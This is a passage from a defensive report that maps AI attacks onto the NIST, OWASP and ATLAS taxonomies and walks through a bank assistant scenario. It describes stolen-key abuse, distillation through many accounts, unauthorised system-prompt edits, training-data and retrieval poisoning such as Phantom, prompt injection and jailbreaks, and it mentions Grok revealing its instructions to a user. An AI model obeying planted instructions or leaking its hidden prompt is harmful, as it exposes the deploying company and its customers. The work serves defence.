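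| Tests of safeguards | Misuse enablement | Prompt injection | Jailbreaking |
| Model spinning | Model poisoning | Data and model poisoning; supply chain | Manipulation of a model |
| Poisoned documents | Data poisoning | Data and model poisoning | Poisoning of training data |
| Web text and links | Indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection; misinformation | Prompt injection; context poisoning |
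| Grok's instructions | No class | No close entry | Valid accounts, if an outsider used an employee's |

The experiments fit these categories well, while most of the poor fits involve accounts or employees. Vassilev and colleagues cover attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, whereas a stolen key works just as well on a service that doesn't use AI. They also include a goal called *misuse enablement*, which means getting around the technical restrictions that an owner places on a system's use. They explain that these restrictions are defences such as system prompts and safety training, not access limits of every kind.

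The taxonomy also sorts attackers by four capabilities: control of training data, control of the model, control of resources the model reads, and *query access*, the ability to send the model requests. A thief with a company's key has the same query access as the company, so the taxonomy cannot distinguish them, though it does recommend identity checks as a defence against harmful prompts.

OWASP comes closer with *unbounded consumption*, its entry for excessive use of a model. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the guide as listing stolen credentials among the ways to trigger expensive computation. This covers the charges to the owner, but not the resale of access or a thief who uses a key lightly for three weeks to attack other companies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the entry also includes copying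 a model, and OWASP recommends quotas on how many requests a single source can make. Someone distilling a model through thousands of accounts can stay under these quotas because each account looks like a separate source.

ATLAS has the category that best fits stolen keys. Its *Valid Accounts* technique includes API keys, according to a copy of the entry on PromptRiskDB, an outside website. PromptRiskDB's *LLM Jacking* reproduces an ATLAS case study of Sysdig's research on thieves who set up a proxy through which they could sell access. The case study classifies the proxy as preparation of resources, although a reseller's business is selling access through it. PromptRiskDB links no defences to either entry.

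A reseller wants the resources, and the huge bills are a side effect, so reselling does not fit *cost harvesting*, a separate ATLAS technique. insidejob's *Cost Harvesting*, another outside copy, describes attackers who deliberately drive up a victim's costs, and distinguishes them from attackers who want the resources for themselves.

*Valid Accounts* fits stolen accounts better than fraudulent ones, because it covers accounts that already exist. ATLAS treats creating accounts as preparation for an attack, but in a distillation campaign, an account opened under a false name breaks the regional limit as soon as someone uses it.

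All three lists partly cover the copying itself. The NIST taxonomy's *model extraction* involves learning a model's architecture and parameters, neither of which a distiller needs. ATLAS, in a version of its wording kept by the threat-data sharing project MISP, describes training a copy on a model's answers, which is very close to distillation. But it presents the copy as a tool for preparing further attacks on the original, whereas the accused companies allegedly wanted a better product.

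The edits to Grok's instructions don't fit well into any of these categories. Vassilev and colleagues discuss people who override a system prompt from outside or steal its text, and their diagram of a model's deployment mentions insider threats only in a list of things it leaves out. OWASP's *hidden context exposure* covers outsiders reading the prompt. By that standard, Grok's disclosure of its instructions to a user in February was a failure, but it is how people found out about the unauthorised edit.

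A company that finds no suitable entry in these lists can turn to ordinary computer security, which has dealt with stolen passwords and dishonest employees for decades. MITRE's older catalogue of intrusions, ATT&CK, now covers some of the overlap between that field and AI security. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) announces AI-focused techniques in the version of 13 October. According to Invicti, OWASP's new appendix matches its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and ATT&CK. The appendix includes two NIST documents on managing AI risk but leaves out NIST's AI 100-2, so anyone who uses both AI 100-2 and OWASP's list has to match them by hand.

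### A bank's customer assistant

Suppose a bank builds an assistant on a model it rents through an API. The assistant searches the bank's documents, looks up balances and remembers each customer's preferences. Employees sign in to update the documents and the system prompt.

| Category | Entry point | Likely harm | Control | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed or stolen identity | The bank's API key or an employee's account | A large bill, or exposure of customer records | Short-lived keys, sign-in checks, spending caps | Bank, with the provider's tools |
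| Evasion of regional and volume limits | Many customer logins | The bank pays for a stranger's model use | Limits per customer; comparison of prompts | Bank; provider |
| Defeat of safeguards | A customer's message | Advice on getting past fraud checks | Refusals and classifiers; keeping secrets out of the input | Provider; bank |
| Altered weights | The provider's model files | Answers that favour one product | Restricted access to the files; tests after each update | Provider; bank for the tests |
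| Poisoned training data | Web pages that the provider collects | False claims about the bank | Filters and source records | Provider |
| Altered standing instructions | An employee's account | The same bad advice to every customer | A second approval; automatic comparison with the approved text | Bank |
| Planted input | A stored document, a link or a saved memory | A false fee, or an instruction that the model obeys | Approved sources and limited permissions; review of memories | Bank; customer for their own memories |

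The bank can base its spending cap on normal traffic. If it handles 20,000 conversations a day at 10,000 tokens each, it uses 200 million tokens, which come to $1,600 a day at the average price of $8 per million used earlier. A daily cap of $5,000 leaves room for busy days and stops a thief long before the bill reaches $100,000. The bank should give its developers a separate key with a much smaller cap, so that the theft of a test key doesn't shut down the assistant.

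Volume limits are an odd problem for the bank because it is unintentionally acting as a reseller. If a distiller opens a few thousand customer logins and sends unrelated prompts through the chat window, the provider sees only the bank's account behaving like a distillation campaign, and might suspend it, taking the assistant away from everyone. Only the bank can tell the logins apart. It could attach an anonymous customer number to each request, so that the provider can report a suspicious customer instead of cutting off the bank.

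The bank should limit the tokens used or money spent on processing each customer's requests, not just the number of requests. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* points out that requests differ enormously in cost, especially when a model reasons at length or an agent turns one request into dozens.

The provider's safeguards focus on dangers such as weapons and hacking. They don't cover details specific to the bank, such as the amount above which it reviews transfers, which a fraudster would like to learn. OWASP, as quoted by Invicti, advises assuming that people can discover anything in the system prompt, the hidden part of a model's input. If the bank keeps its fraud thresholds in ordinary software instead, a jailbreak can't reveal them.

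The bank can do least about the model's weights and training data. It has no copy of the weights to scan, and it can't see what data the provider collected. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can poison a public dataset that is distributed as a list of web addresses, by buying a listed domain that has come up for sale and replacing its pages. The dataset's publisher can guard against this by publishing a *hash* of each page, a short code computed from its content, so that the developer can tell if the page has changed. The hash doesn't help if the page already contained the poison when the publisher listed it. The bank can ask whether its provider makes such checks, and it can test every new version of the model with a fixed set of questions about its products before customers use it. If the bank trains the model further on its customers' conversations, it also becomes responsible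 for checking that data for poison.

Planted input takes the most work for the bank to defend against. A mortgage broker might send a brochure with a false interest rate, and an employee might add it to the document store. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack called Phantom, in which a single poisoned document in such a store was enough to manipulate answers. The bank can require approval for new documents and keep customers' uploads in a separate store that the assistant searches only for that customer. For important figures such as rates and fees, ordinary software can take the number from the bank's database and insert it into the answer, so that no document can change it.

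Instructions in a document are more dangerous when the assistant can act on them. HackerDNA describes Willison's "lethal trifecta" check, under which an agent is in serious danger if it can do all three of the following: reach private data, read untrusted text and send information out. The bank's assistant needs the first two, so the bank should prevent it from sending email or loading images from outside addresses. The bank can also divide the work between two models, as Vassilev and colleagues suggest, and give the one that reads uploaded documents no access to accounts. It could test these measures by rehearsing an attack. MITRE CTID's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) describes exercises that imitate prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, and a public release of the code is planned.

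Customers can do very little in any category. They can delete a memory they don't recognise, compare an answer with their statement, and report a mistake, but none of this protects someone who has no reason to suspect the answer.

### Strength of evidence and size of harm

Ranked by how well the evidence shows that the attack works against real products, the categories come out roughly as follows:

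1. Borrowed or stolen identity. Several investigators have handled thefts independently, and the victims have the bills.
2. Defeat of safeguards. AISI and FAR.AI have broken widely used models, and attackers have done so outside tests.
3. Planted input. Assistants have cited planted pages, and attackers have stolen keys through prompt injection, though the audits disagree about how often ordinary answers change.
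4. Altered standing instructions. xAI admitted two edits and the public saw the results, but only one company is involved.
5. Evasion of regional and volume limits. The accusations are detailed and come from several companies and agencies, but outsiders can't check the traffic.
6. Altered weights. Experiments leave little doubt that training can install a slant. No confirmed attack has got a slanted model into wide use.
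7. Poisoned training data. Experiments have worked on smaller models, but nobody has shown an outsider doing this to a large commercial one.

The middle of this list is debatable. Someone who trusts the US agencies' advisory more could reasonably put evasion above the edits to Grok.

OWASP also had to weigh evidence against concern. For the 2026 edition, it collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, and combined them with a vote by practitioners. The vote made up three quarters of each risk's score and the incidents one quarter. Prompt injection came first, though on incidents alone it would have dropped out of the top ten. Misinformation came near the top on incidents but did poorly in the vote, and it finished seventh.

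OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect", in which companies fight it so hard that few successful attacks reach a database. That may be part of the reason, but the count would also be low if few attackers tried or if victims never noticed, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Vulnerability databases also mainly record software flaws. Stolen keys and employees' edits usually aren't software flaws, so the attacks with the best evidence in the eight cases may hardly appear in OWASP's data.

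The order of harm can be quite different, because evidence accumulates where people notice the damage. A rough estimate of the expected loss in a year is

$$E = p \times n \times h$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the attack, $n$ is the number of people or accounts it affects, and $h$ is the average loss for each. If the bank has a 10% chance of losing $100,000 to a stolen key, the expected loss is $10,000. Now suppose there is a 0.1% chance that someone edits the system prompt so that the assistant leaves out a fee, and that a million customers lose $20 each before anyone notices. This attack is a hundred times less likely, but its expected loss is $20,000, twice as much. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the expected loss depends on $n$, which keeps growing while an attack goes unnoticed.

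Altered weights and poisoned training data could have the largest $n$, since one model may serve thousands of companies. They are also the hardest to repair. The bank can replace a stolen key in minutes and restore an old system prompt almost as fast, but a provider that finds poisoned training data may have to train the model again. The bank would need another model in the meantime, and it has to arrange that before anything goes wrong.
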